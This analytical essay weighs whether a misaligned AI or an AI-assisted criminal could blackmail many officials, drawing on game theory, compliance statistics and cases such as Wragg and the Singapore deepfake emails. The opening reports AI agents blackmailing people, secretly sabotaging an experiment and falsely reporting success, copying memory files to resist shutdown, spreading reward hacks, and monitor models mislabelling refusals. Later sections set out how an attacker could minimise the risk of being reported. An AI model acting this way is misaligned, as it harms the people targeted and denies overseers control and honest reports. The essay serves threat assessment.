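To threaten many officials, a misaligned AI would have to do more than any of these agents did. It would have to look for secrets that nobody had pointed out to it. The agents in the 2025 tests came across the affair while reading their mail, and Gemini searched the personnel files because a user asked. If the operator's account is true, MJ Rathbun searched for material on its own, but only after Shambaugh had rejected its code. An agent that planned ahead would collect secrets before it needed them, and none of these studies tested for that.

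An agent running an extortion campaign would also have to keep track of dozens of people it had threatened, remember what each had agreed to do, and notice when one of them was about to talk. Every blackmail test involved one victim, one secret and one decision, and ended soon after the agent acted. Agents now manage long software projects, so they could probably handle the record-keeping, but the tests did not measure whether agents would keep pursuing a harmful aim of their own for that long.

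Secrecy would be harder. In 2025, Opus 4 nearly always described its harmful actions openly, and Anthropic found that it consistently failed when told to do something harmful without being noticed. By 2026, some models could hide what they did. In the research-project simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled an experiment it objected to and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted this only when the project lead asked detailed questions. In a simulation inspired by MJ Rathbun, Gemini had instructions to accept a shutdown but copied its memory files to a public website. When its operator told it to remove the copy, it made a secret one.

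These deceptions had to last only a few simulated exchanges, and a good question was enough to uncover one of them. Blackmail is also harder to hide than sabotage. An agent can disable an experiment without anyone noticing, but to blackmail someone it has to reveal itself to the victim, who may be able to switch it off. In a campaign lasting weeks, the agent would stay hidden only if every official it had threatened kept quiet.

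Finally, an AI trying to reach officials in many offices would need its copies there to cooperate, or at least to behave alike. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers indirect evidence from 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty automatic check that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade code that merely returned the answer needed to pass the check. Vaid let them see a shared record of their teammates' work.

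When the record contained only honest work, 4% of the agents cheated. When it contained a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw the cheat also cheated. Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes similar behaviour in a less controlled setting, a DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents were working on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and a way to exploit it spread through the agents' shared library. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

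Seeing an example was enough to influence these agents, and they did not have to conspire. If a ministry's agents share a log or folder, a record of one agent's successful threat might therefore influence the others.

Vaid's results also give several reasons for doubt. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty check in all 84 cases. Warnings from an honest agent also reduced cheating. In the networks, 12% cheated after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. The habit hardly carried over to a new agent. Among new agents given only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated on the next problem if the previous agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had seen none. Office assistants usually start each session afresh, so a bad example would probably have to stay in the shared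 record to keep spreading. Blackmail is also a far more serious offence than tricking a faulty check, and developers train their models much harder to avoid it.

Copies could also help one another by failing to report what they see. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had complied. When the prompt warned that developers would use "non-compliant" labels to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly labelled the refusal as compliance in 86% of cases. When the prompt instead said that the wrong label would count against the refusals, it mislabelled 17%. GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11% when given the original warning.

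The refusals concerned mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems, so the Claude judges were protecting conduct that many people would defend. They might well report a copy that was blackmailing a minister. But an office that uses one Claude model to monitor another would depend on the monitor judging the other's conduct to be wrong.

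## When a threatened official gives in

An official who receives a threat has to decide whether to meet the demand. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, the economist Ellsberg (1968) modeled this decision as a small game. The victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can then punish or hold back. The threatener may punish a victim who complied or spare one who resisted, so the official has to guess how the threatener would respond to each choice before making it.

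### The official's choice

Complying makes sense only if it costs the official less than the exposure it prevents:

cost of the demand + expected cost of later demands < (chance of exposure after refusal − chance of exposure after compliance) × harm of exposure

The leverage is the harm exposure would do to the official, multiplied by how much compliance lowers the chance of exposure. Suppose exposure would do 100 units of harm, counting the lost job, the damaged marriage and anything else that matters to the official. If the chance of exposure is 60% after a refusal and 40% after compliance, the leverage is 20 units. Complying with a demand that does 15 units of harm is better than refusing if no more demands follow. If the official expects later demands to add 10 units, the total is 25, and refusing is better.

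A blackmailer's leverage is the difference between how likely the official thinks publication is after refusing and how likely after giving in. If the official expects a 95% chance of publication after refusing and a 90% chance after giving in, the leverage is only 5 percentage points. A blackmailer who would publish only 30% of the time after a refusal, but whom the official fully trusts to stay silent in return for compliance, has a leverage of 30 points.

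An official might comply once and plan to refuse the next demand. Refusing would avoid further concessions but raise the risk of exposure, because the blackmailer may respond by publishing. Complying the first time therefore protects the official less than it seems to, whether the official refuses later demands or keeps meeting them.

Complying with a corrupt demand also gives the blackmailer a second secret. If exposing both would do 200 units of harm and the chances of exposure stay the same, the leverage behind the next demand is 40. A blackmailer therefore has good reason to start with a small demand, and the official has more reason to refuse it than its size suggests.

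Hardly anyone who has just received a threat will work through this condition, and all the numbers in it are guesses. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art and not a matter of logic, because each side's estimates of gains and risks are subjective. The condition is still useful because it separates two things the official has to believe: that the blackmailer will publish after a refusal and will stay silent after compliance.

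### Believing the threat

Once an official has refused, publishing the secret no longer gets the blackmailer what they asked for. It takes effort, may leave traces for the police and uses up the secret. The distinctive problem with threats that would hurt both sides, according to *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), is that the threatener has no incentive to carry them out, either before or after the victim refuses. The threatener would still like to be bound to carry out the threat, because a victim who sees punishment as certain usually gives in before it happens.

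Ellsberg listed four ways to make such a threat plausible. Threateners can commit irrevocably to carrying it out, stake something they will lose if they back down, leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or appear irrational. Some threateners really are irrational. A furious former lover who threatens to tell the newspapers needs none of these techniques, because revenge is enough reason to carry out the threat.

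*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) examines threateners who cannot commit to carrying out their threats. If carrying out a threat would leave the threatener worse off, it cannot extract any money, because the victim knows it is empty. A blackmailer who cannot commit to publishing therefore needs some other reason to do so, such as a buyer for the story or a rival who would benefit from the official's fall.

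A blackmailer who publishes the secret also risks being reported. InvestSMART relays an argument by the American judge Richard Posner that a victim whose secret is out has nothing left to lose by going to the police. The argument fails if the secret is itself a crime, which may be why an official who has taken a bribe is a better target than one who has had an affair.

A blackmailer with many targets has another reason to carry out a threat, because doing so frightens the next target. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models a pressure group that approaches officials one after another. Some groups always punish a refusal, while others lose something by punishing and would rather not. The officials don't know which kind they face, but they can see what happened to everyone before them. If the group leaves one refusal unpunished, every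 later official knows it was bluffing.

The paper's worked example has ten officials. Each would normally want a bribe worth 3 to do the favour, and the group can do each of them 1.3 of harm but loses 1 by doing so. At the start, the officials think there is less than a 15% chance that they face a group that always punishes. Even so, a group that dislikes punishing would punish a refusal by any of the first six, because enough officials remain for the punishment to influence. The first six therefore accept 1.7 instead of 3. As fewer officials remain, the threat weakens and the bribe needed rises again.

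The model depends on later officials seeing what happened to earlier ones, but blackmail normally takes place in private. Schelling argued that people can stake their reputation in bargaining only if others learn both the original demand and the outcome. When a newspaper reports a minister's affair, other ministers can't tell whether the minister had refused a blackmailer. A blackmailer could tell the next target that the story was punishment for refusing, but anyone who had read it could make the same claim.

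Taking credit in public also carries a risk. Dal Bó and colleagues note in their 2006 paper on bribes and threats that an attack in the press or the courts can backfire if it suggests that the target was honest. A blackmailer therefore wants the next official, but not the public, to know why the story appeared. Telling that official also gives them evidence about the earlier crime.

### Believing the promise of silence

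A contract is believable partly because either side can sue if the other breaks it. Schelling observed that the "right" to be sued is the power to make a promise. Blackmailers don't have this power. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him. Both would be better off if the promise were binding, but neither can find a way to make it so.

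The economist Mikko Leppämäki's paper *Blackmail* models a blackmailer who cannot commit to not demanding more later. Handing over photographs or deleting a file proves very little, because the blackmailer may have kept a copy.

Shavell and Spier found that the prospect of further payments can keep a blackmailer quiet. Suppose the blackmailer would gain from publishing and can publish only once. If both sides know that the relationship will end on a certain date, the blackmailer will publish on that date whatever the official has paid, so the official won't make the last payment. But then the blackmailer has no reason to wait for that payment, so the official won't make the one before it either. The same reasoning rules out every earlier payment, so the official never pays and the blackmailer publishes.

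When the payments have no fixed end, a blackmailer can have reason to keep the secret. If a newspaper would pay $10,000 for the story and the official pays $1,000 a month, a patient blackmailer earns more by staying quiet for as long as the payments continue. The official must then keep paying indefinitely for that silence.

Many officials' time in office has a fixed end, because terms expire and ministers get reshuffled. A blackmailer who wants favours loses most of their reason to stay silent when the official leaves office, unless the official can still pay money. By Shavell and Spier's reasoning, a politician who has announced their retirement should be harder to blackmail than a civil servant with twenty years to go. A demand for a single vote has the same weakness, because the official has nothing left to withhold after the vote.

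A blackmailer also cannot easily build a reputation for keeping quiet, because the public sees the scandals that break but not the secrets a blackmailer has kept. Earlier victims could vouch for the blackmailer, but they would have to reveal themselves to do it.

### What changes when the blackmailer uses AI, or is one

AI makes exposure after a refusal more likely in two ways. A program can send a file to a spouse, an employer and forty journalists with almost no effort. An attacker with thousands of targets also has more reason to carry out the early threats than one with ten, because there are more future victims to convince. However, the main deterrent to publishing has always been the risk of arrest, which stays much the same when a program sends the file.

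Automation might also help a blackmailer commit to a threat. Schelling suggested that threateners can hand the decision to an agent who gains by carrying out the threat and bears none of the consequences. A system that will publish the material unless somebody stops it could serve as that agent. But the official has only the blackmailer's description of the system, and anyone who can set it up can probably switch it off. Schelling also pointed out that once a threat has failed, both sides would prefer to undo it.

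A misaligned AI in the official's own office can't sell the story to a newspaper, and the official may be able to have it shut down before it sends anything. If that possibility reduced the chance of exposure after refusal from 60% to 45% in the example above, the leverage would drop from 20 to 5. But an AI that expects to be shut down anyway may have nothing to lose by publishing. Officials can't learn which to expect from the blackmail tests of 2025, which didn't cover what the agent would do after a refusal.

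AI makes an extortionist's promise of silence harder to believe. A secret that a model finds in a mailbox is still there afterward, and may also be in the AI agent's notes and in logs on someone else's servers. If the secret came from breach data, other criminals may have the same file, and paying one of them doesn't stop the others from using it.

An AI agent also has trouble making promises that hold over time. If it starts each session afresh, it may not know what it promised earlier, and could find the same email next week and make the same demand. One copy's promise gives no assurance about what other copies or later versions will do. The agent could write the promise down for later sessions to read, but the note would be evidence of blackmail that the operator might find.

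Criminals who extort companies can make their promises more believable by using one name for years, so that victims and their negotiators can find out how the group behaved before. An anonymous sender with a new email address has no such record. The sender may have to keep changing addresses to avoid arrest, which makes them harder to trust.

### Demands on an official's powers

Money is easy to demand because nearly everyone can pay something, the blackmailer can see it arrive, and half the sum is still worth half as much. An official act, however, is useful to a blackmailer only if the official has the power to perform it, its performance can be checked, and it changes the result.

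Officials often lack the power to do what an attacker demands. Schelling describes police traffic tickets that carry serial numbers and can't be erased. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer drop the matter, so threatening the officer achieves nothing. Other procedures have a similar effect unintentionally. An official may be unable to comply because the bidding has closed, the case has gone to another judge, or the permit needs a colleague's signature. An attacker who knows an office only from its email may not realise this until after making the demand.

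In Dal Bó and colleagues' 2006 model, the official sometimes cannot comply, perhaps because a superior or a journalist is watching, and the group doesn't know this in advance. The group punishes the official anyway, because in the model it carries out its threats. If only one official in five can comply, the group has to carry out four punishments for each favour it gets. Cheap publishing makes those punishments less expensive, but four scandals for each favour would still attract attention in most governments.

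A blackmailer can only check that an official has complied if the compliance is visible. Schelling argued that a threat has to attach to overt acts and leave as little room for judgement as possible, since any loophole gives both sides an excuse to avoid a painful outcome. A recorded vote in parliament is easy to check. But an official who promises to "speak up for the project" in a closed meeting can say nothing and report that the others were against it, and a planning officer can approve a building with so many conditions that nobody will build it. Schelling notes that the compulsory secret ballot protects voters because nobody can see how they voted and punish them for it.

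The official's act must also change the outcome. One member's vote doesn't decide most questions in a large parliament. A blackmailer who needs three members of a committee, each of whom would give in 30% of the time, gets all three less than 3% of the time if they decide independently. A customs officer, a procurement officer or a judge sitting alone can make the whole decision. For a blackmailer who wants decisions, such officials may be more useful than a well-known legislator.

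Demands for information avoid most of these difficulties. An official can copy a document or forward a list of names without anyone else's agreement, the blackmailer can see at once what has arrived, and each item is useful by itself. The official also gives up very little at the time, so the blackmailer needs much less leverage than he would to get a ruling.

### Threats combined with bribes

If the leverage is too small for the demand, a blackmailer can make up the difference with a reward. In the 2006 model of Dal Bó and colleagues, an official accepts a corrupt deal when

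bribe + harm threatened for refusing ≥ cost to the official of taking part

The burdens of taking part include guilt, the trouble of keeping the deal secret and the risk of discovery. If an official would need 30 to make up for these burdens and the leverage is worth 20, a bribe of 10 is enough, while a group without a threat would have to pay 30. Threats therefore make bribes cheaper, and groups that could not otherwise afford to influence an official can now do so. In the model, officials believe both the threat and the offer, but an anonymous blackmailer would first have to convince them of both.

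The group in the model pays no more than it must, so the official is equally badly off whether they accept or refuse. The threat therefore makes public office less attractive even to people who would never give in. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that able candidates will stay away, and a blackmail campaign could have this effect even if it changed no official's decisions.

Raising officials' pay could make them less likely to give in, since a well-paid official has more to lose from getting caught in a corrupt deal. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found that better-paid Italian municipal politicians were significantly more likely to prevent corruption in procurement, mainly because sitting politicians changed their behavior rather than because better people entered office. Criminal groups responded by attacking them more often. The effect of higher pay on blackmail is less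 clear, because an official who risks a good salary by complying could also lose it if the blackmailer exposes them.

The best-documented combination of rewards and compromising evidence comes from Peru. In *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido used the records of Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the country's intelligence service in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori. Montesinos paid judges, opposition politicians and the owners of television channels, and filmed many of the meetings. He paid the channel owners about a hundred times as much as the judges and politicians. McMillan and Zoido concluded from this difference that the news media were the strongest check on the government.

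Montesinos could have threatened almost anyone in Peru, yet he paid bribes. That fits the prediction that a group able to both bribe and threaten will do both. His films of the payments also eased the problem of trust, since each one incriminated both him and the person he paid. Schelling proposed something similar for a kidnapper's prisoner, who might commit a disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper so that each could expose the other. The arrangement failed in September 2000, when a television channel broadcast a film of Montesinos paying a congressman, and Fujimori's government fell within months.

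Montesinos had the power of the state behind him, so he could offer the people he paid protection from prosecution. They also knew who he was and expected to deal with him for years. A criminal with a language model has none of these advantages. A misaligned AI in a government office might be known to its victims and deal with them every day, but it could offer them little protection from prosecution.

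### How often people comply

Nobody has measured how often officials give in to blackmail. There are figures for other groups, and they differ enormously.

In October 2020, an extortionist demanded 40 bitcoin from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, after stealing the therapy records of about 33,000 of its patients. While the company refused to pay, the extortionist published about a hundred records a day. This resembles Schelling's advice to break a large threat into smaller ones, so that carrying out the first few makes the rest believable. The company still didn't pay. The extortionist then emailed the patients and asked each for €200, or €500 if they missed the first deadline.

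The Finnish district court that convicted a hacker in 2024 counted more than 20,000 attempts to extort patients and 20 that succeeded, about one in a thousand. Some patients may have paid without telling anyone, but the rate would still be very low even if ten times as many had paid. The secrets were real and intimate, and the price was modest. But a file with the whole database had already appeared online by the time the emails arrived, so exposure was about as likely after paying as after refusing.

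An official who receives a private threat from one person, with nothing yet published, has more reason to comply than those patients had. An official singled out in the newspaper for an affair also can't count on the sympathy that someone can expect when their records leak along with those of 33,000 others.

Mass "sextortion" emails, which usually claim that the sender has filmed the recipient watching pornography, are mostly bluffs. In *Spams Meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019), Masarah Paquet-Clouston and colleagues traced the bitcoin payments behind 4.3 million of these emails and found at least $1.3 million in revenue over 11 months. If the average payment was $500, about 2,600 payments were made, or 0.06% of the number of emails. The true rate is probably lower, since the senders must have sent many more emails than the researchers had. These emails show what a crude threat can earn when most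 recipients know it is false, so they are a poor guide to a threat that quotes an official's own messages.

Organisations pay much more often. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims, reported that victims paid in 23% of its cases in the third quarter of 2025, down from about 85% in early 2019. In cases where the criminals had only stolen data, 19% paid. A company can often pay lawfully, out of its budget and with a lawyer's advice, and it can ask a negotiator whether the group usually keeps its word. An official has to decide alone, and would commit a crime by giving in to a demand for a corrupt decision.

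If 450 officials with real secrets each received a demand, an attacker could expect less than one payment at the rate in the Vastaamo case, and about 85 at the rate among Coveware's clients.

Spies are a closer comparison to officials, because they betrayed public duties. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), written for a research centre of the US Defense Department, covers 209 people. Coercion was among their rarest motives, well behind money, divided loyalties and grievances against an employer.

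The figures don't show that threats against officials rarely work, because the study counts only people whom the authorities identified as spies. It leaves out officials who refused a blackmailer and those who gave in but were never identified. Foreign services may also have made few threats because a willing source is easier to manage than a frightened one, who always has a reason to confess. The figures do suggest that professionals with plenty of time and money haven't relied much on blackmail.

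### The Westminster case

An official complied in one recent case, although nobody is known to have used AI in it. In January 2024 William Wragg, a Conservative MP and vice-chairman of the committee that represents the party's backbenchers, started talking to a man called "Charlie" on the dating app Grindr. They exchanged naked photographs within hours, according to the BBC's *I felt enormous guilt, says ex-MP in honeytrap scandal*. Charlie did not turn up for a date, then asked for the phone numbers of other men who worked in Parliament, once giving Wragg two minutes to send them. Wragg gave him about a dozen, including those of several MPs.

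When the story broke in April 2024, Wragg told The Times that he was scared because the man had "compromising things" on him, the BBC's *William Wragg* reports. He had given some of the numbers but not all, and had told the man to stop. Months later, when the BBC asked whether it had been blackmail, he said he didn't know. There had been no explicit threat, but he "felt a threat", and he had also wanted to please Charlie. Fear and affection seem to have worked together, much as threats and bribes do in Dal Bó and colleagues' model.

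The request was very easy to meet because the numbers were on Wragg's phone, sending them took seconds, and he needed nobody's permission. A two-minute deadline left him no time to think about the consequences. Charlie then asked Wragg to back up his own false claim to have once been Wragg's researcher. Wragg agreed, and later said he regretted this most.

Complying didn't keep the matter secret. Politico reported on the messages in April, and Wragg admitted his part to a journalist. He resigned the Conservative whip, which meant leaving the party's group in Parliament, gave up his posts on two committees, and went to hospital with suicidal thoughts. The photographs alone might have brought him embarrassment and some sympathy. But he had also handed over the numbers, which made friends and colleagues targets of the same scheme, and a minister called this "exceptionally inappropriate".

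Wragg had announced in 2022 that he would not stand again, so he had less of a political career to protect than most MPs. He evidently feared personal harm as well. An attacker, human or AI, who judged secrets only by their effect on a career would have underestimated the harm he feared and expected him to refuse.

The messages from Charlie and a second persona, "Abi", reached dozens of politicians, advisers and journalists. Martin's *Labour politician charged over 'honey trap' WhatsApp messages sent to MPs* reports that the timing raised suspicions of espionage, but that no evidence linked the messages to the Chinese hacking the government had recently warned about. Police have said they don't believe a foreign state was involved.

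In September 2025, police charged Oliver Steadman, a former Labour councillor in London, with one count of blackmail and five of improper use of a public communications network, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Man charged following investigation into a series of unsolicited messages*. The blackmail charge alleges that he made unwarranted demands with menaces to Wragg for the phone numbers of up to 12 people. Four of the other charges concern indecent images he allegedly sent to other people. At the first hearing, the prosecutor said all the charges were linked, according to the BBC's *Ex-Labour councillor in court over 'honeytrap' case*.

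Henrys reports in *Ex-Labour councillor denies blackmail plot against Tory MP* that Steadman has pleaded not guilty to blackmail and entered no pleas to the other charges at the hearing. The judge set a three-week trial to begin on 4 October 2027. Until then, it remains an allegation that he was Charlie and that the requests for phone numbers amounted to blackmail. The court may also have to consider whether phone numbers count as property under the Theft Act.

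## Why threats to many officials tend to be reported

A blackmailer who threatens a hundred officials rather than one needs all hundred to keep quiet, because a single report can alert the police, the press and the other targets. AI makes each threat easier to send, but every additional target is another person who might report it.

### The chance of at least one report

Suppose each official reports a threat with probability *p*, whatever the others do. Each stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* officials all stay silent is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. In every other case somebody reports, which gives

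chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, the chance of at least one report is 40% with 10 targets and 99.4% with 100. With 14 targets, a report is more likely than not.

| Chance that each official reports | 3 targets | 10 targets | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
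| 15% | 39% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To threaten 100 officials with at most a 10% risk of even one report, an attacker would need targets so frightened that only about one in 950 would ever report a threat.

Someone other than the official may report the threat. In September 2025, a threat to the Malaysian MP Wong Chen went to his office's general complaints address, and a staff member opened it, according to The Sun Malaysia's *PKR MPs hit by AI Deepfake blackmail using crypto demands*. A spouse or colleague might also call the police, so *p* has to account for everyone who learns of the threat.

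Officials also differ in how willing they are to report threats, which hurts an attacker who can't tell who is likely to report. If an attacker threatens ten officials who each independently have a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 40%. If nine would never report and the tenth would do so half the time, the average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report rises to 50%.

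### Clustered, isolated and late reports

Officials in the same government often have similar reasons to trust or distrust the police. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of them would ever report and a 50% chance that each would report with a probability of 10%. The average is again 5%, but with 100 targets the chance of at least one report is only about 50%. After a first report, other officials may see that they are not alone and come forward, which can turn one complaint into dozens but doesn't make the first one more likely.

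A report exposes a campaign only if somebody connects it with other threats. If one official reports being threatened over an affair, it may look like a private quarrel. Suppose investigators recognised a campaign only after two reports, and each target had a 5% chance (*p*) of reporting. They would then recognise 9% of campaigns with 10 targets and 96% of campaigns with 100. Failure to connect reports therefore protects small campaigns far more than large ones.

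A report can also come too late. Once William Wragg had sent his colleagues' phone numbers, for example, reporting the threat could not have undone the disclosure. If half of all reports came only after the official had complied, the chance of a timely warning would fall from 40% to 22% with 10 targets, but would still be 92% with 100. A late report may still help investigators undo a corrupt decision, such as by having a permit revoked, and it ends the attacker's hold on that official.

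### The Singapore emails

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information said in *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024) that more than 100 recipients in over 30 government agencies had reported extortion emails since 26 November 2024. The sender demanded 50,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency that tracks the US dollar, in return for not publishing a compromising video. Each email contained a supposed screenshot from the video. The emails were identical except for the recipient's face in the screenshot, which the sender had apparently copied from public sources such as LinkedIn.

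Chiu and Lim (2024) report that twelve male political office-holders in Singapore, including five Cabinet ministers, received the extortion emails (*In Singapore, political office-holders, gov't agencies among over 100 victims of blackmail*). Singapore's Ministry of Health (2024) reported that hospital staff also received them, from several sender addresses (*Statement on Extortionary Emails Sent to Staff of Public Healthcare Institutions*).

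The Singapore Police Force described the emails in a public warning, *Police Advisory On Extortionary Emails* (2024), on the afternoon of 27 November. The government published its own statement the next day, two days after the first reports to its technology agency, and named the political office-holders. This warned the public in advance that any such video would be fake, so the sender had even less to threaten the office-holders with. Nobody had reported losing money.

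Between March and April 2024, police in Singapore took more than 170 reports of similar threats, sent by post with faked photographs, according to the Singapore Police Force's *12 Persons Investigated Following Police Investigations Into Extortionary Mails Involving Manipulated Photographs* (2024). In one case, a 50-year-old wrote to the email address in the letter and lost S$20,000. The 12 people under investigation had allegedly supplied overseas syndicates with things such as bank accounts and SIM cards.

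None of these figures gives a value for *p*. They count only people who came forward, so they can't show how many recipients deleted the threat or paid quietly. In a similar wave that month, South Korean police received reports from 30 local councillors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Could it be Mayor?*. An officer quoted in the same newspaper's *Who Is the Next Target?* said that other councillors might not have reported.

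Blackmailers targeted 10 Malaysian politicians with fake sex videos in September 2025, according to MustShareNews' *10 Malaysian politicians targeted in AI sex video blackmail, scammers demand S$127K*. Two days after the first report, police had received four, according to Bernama's *Four Reports Of AI Video Blackmail Attempts Targeting Elected Officials Received* (2025). If all 10 politicians had received their emails by then, fewer than half had gone to the police, even though the threats were false and almost identical. The four reports were still enough to reveal the pattern.

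Hong Kong's police knew of more than a hundred victims of crudely altered images by December 2024 but had arrested nobody, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*. City University of Hong Kong's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2025) warned that emails of this kind, which had begun in November 2024, had spread beyond Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao. An anonymous sender who wants cryptocurrency can ignore a hundred police reports and try another country, but one who wants to control a government's decisions can't ignore them, because the reports will prompt the government to look for officials who complied.

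The Asian cases are also easy for defenders. The recipients knew the images were false and had little to hide from the police. After the first warning, anyone who received the same email could recognise it.

### How many victims stay silent

Surveys of people threatened with the release of their intimate images give a rough idea of how often victims report threats to expose real secrets. Ray and Henry (2024), in *Sextortion*, reviewed 24 studies of such threats. In three of them, 13%, 17% and 18% of victims went to the police. About one in three victims in some studies told nobody. In one study, 81% of those who kept quiet felt ashamed or embarrassed, and 68% feared what would happen if they told someone.

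In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in 10 countries. Among those who had experienced such abuse, 38.8% had reported it, 14.3% had told someone without reporting it, 30.9% had told nobody, and the rest preferred not to say. The reporting rate is higher than in Ray and Henry's review partly because it includes complaints to online platforms. The survey also covered images that somebody took or shared without making a threat. Many victims had reason to doubt that reporting would help, since for every response on the survey's list, more of the people who tried it found it unhelpful than helpful.

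In the Netherlands, too, only a small share of sextortion victims seek help, according to *Sextortion Is Common, but Victims Receive Little Support* (Pijlman, 2026). Some didn't seek help because they were ashamed, and others because they thought the incident wasn't serious enough.

These victims differ from officials in ways that could make *p* either higher or lower for officials. Almost half of the perpetrators in the ten-country survey were current or former partners, whom a victim may want to protect or deal with privately. An official has no such tie to an anonymous blackmailer and may have a security office to call. But an official may lose their career if the secret comes out, which few of the people surveyed had to fear.

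Politicians also leave many open threats unreported. In a Swedish survey from around 2014, only 17% said they had reported threats to the police, according to The Local. Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research (2026) found that 44% of back-office staff in US legislatures had reported at least one incident of harassment, threats or violence. Most such incidents don't involve a secret the victim wants to keep, so blackmail might go unreported more often. But a politician who gets abuse every week may ignore most of it, and a demand with a deadline is harder to ignore.

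Even if few officials report threats, a blackmailer who targets many of them is likely to be reported. If 13% to 18% of officials went to the police, a blackmailer with 10 targets would have a 75% to 86% chance of being reported at least once.

### True secrets and individual wording

An official can report a threat based on fabricated material without admitting anything. Reporting a threat over a real affair means telling at least one more person about it, and an official who took a bribe would have to confess to a crime. Officials should therefore be less likely to report threats based on true secrets, which would lower *p*, but nobody has measured by how much among officials.

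The Vastaamo case in Finland shows that people do report threats to expose real secrets. More than 24,000 people reported receiving demands, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*. That is nearly three-quarters of the patients in the stolen database. But going to therapy is not an offence, and the patients could read in the news that thousands of others were in the same position. Even with that many complaints, more than two years passed between the demands in 2020 and the hacker's arrest in France in February 2023, according to The Independent.

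If only 1% of officials who had taken bribes reported a threat, the chance of at least one report would be about 10% with 10 targets and 63% with 100. An attacker might accept a 10% risk but probably not a 63% risk.

Wording each threat individually would also help the attacker by making reports less likely and harder to connect with one another. Singapore's police could describe the fake screenshots in a sentence, and Wong Chen dismissed his as "lazy and unprofessional". A threat that quoted an official's own messages would match no public description, and the official might believe that nobody else had received one. Investigators could still connect the threats through a shared payment address, or by noticing that all the quoted messages came from one ministry's mail server.

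The attacker's mistakes would undo much of this advantage. The cautious search in the earlier example would pick out 45 officials with a real secret and five without one. If those with a secret report 1% of the time and those without one report 20% of the time, the chance of at least one report is 79%. Without the five mistakes, it would be 36%. An attacker who relies on shame to keep targets silent must therefore almost never accuse the wrong person.

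### A few decisive officials

A patient attacker could avoid most of the risk by threatening very few people. Only officials who receive a demand count toward *n*, not everyone whose mail the attacker has read. With AI, an attacker could search 10,000 mailboxes and threaten only the three most useful officials. The chance that at least one of them reports the threat would be 14% at a reporting rate of 5%, and 3% at a rate of 1%.

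Three or four people can be enough to change a close vote. In a legislature of 100 members, a bill that would fail by 53 votes to 47 passes by 51 to 49 if four opponents switch sides. If each of the four either complies or reports, and *p* is 5%, the chance that at least one reports is 19%. The attacker could demand only that opponents miss the vote, but seven would then have to stay away for the bill to pass by 47 to 46, which raises the chance of a report to 30%.

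Most officials probably won't comply so readily. Suppose that 30% comply and keep quiet, 5% report, and the other 65% refuse without telling anyone. The attacker approaches them one at a time and stops after getting enough votes. Quiet refusals cost the attacker a target but raise no alarm, so the chance that one official complies before anyone reports is 30 ÷ (30 + 5), or about 86%. If *c* is the share who comply and the attacker needs *k* of them, then

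chance of getting *k* officials before any report = (*c* ÷ (*c* + *p*))ᵏ

The chance of coercing four officials is 54% if 5% of those threatened report it, but only 20% if 15% do. Even at the higher reporting rate, the chance of coercing a single official is 67%, so the attacker does much better when a decision depends on one person.

The formula also assumes that the attacker never runs out of people to threaten. At 30% compliance, the attacker would have to threaten about 13 people on average to get four to comply. If 5% of members have a serious secret, as in the earlier example of searching mailboxes, only two or three of the 53 opponents would have one. The attacker would then fall short of four votes even if all of them complied.

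Small committees are easier to sway through extortion. If a committee of 11 is about to reject a proposal by six votes to five, changing one vote reverses the result. There is about a 26% chance that at least one of the six opponents has a serious secret. If the attacker finds 90% of such secrets and 30% of those threatened comply, the chance of reversing the result is about 8%.

An attacker who didn't care which committee to influence could search a hundred of them and expect to sway about eight. But that would mean threatening about 27 members. If each had a 5% chance of reporting the threat, the chance of at least one report would be 75%, even if the search produced no false accusations. The attacker could run a much smaller risk by stopping after the first success, but would then influence only that committee's decision, whatever it concerned.

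When one procurement officer or judge makes a decision alone, the chance that a threat is reported is *p*. The number of officials in the government then offers no protection, though the attacker still needs a secret about that person.

A blackmailer who keeps using the same official also gives that official more chances to report. Ray and Henry describe an analysis of a Reddit forum for victims, in which the extortionist asked for more money in 93% of the cases where a victim had paid. If an official had a 5% chance of reporting each new demand, 10 demands would carry the same 40% risk of a report as one demand to each of 10 officials. The risk could be lower because an official who has already complied has more to hide. It could also be higher if the demands grow until the official decides that confessing is better.

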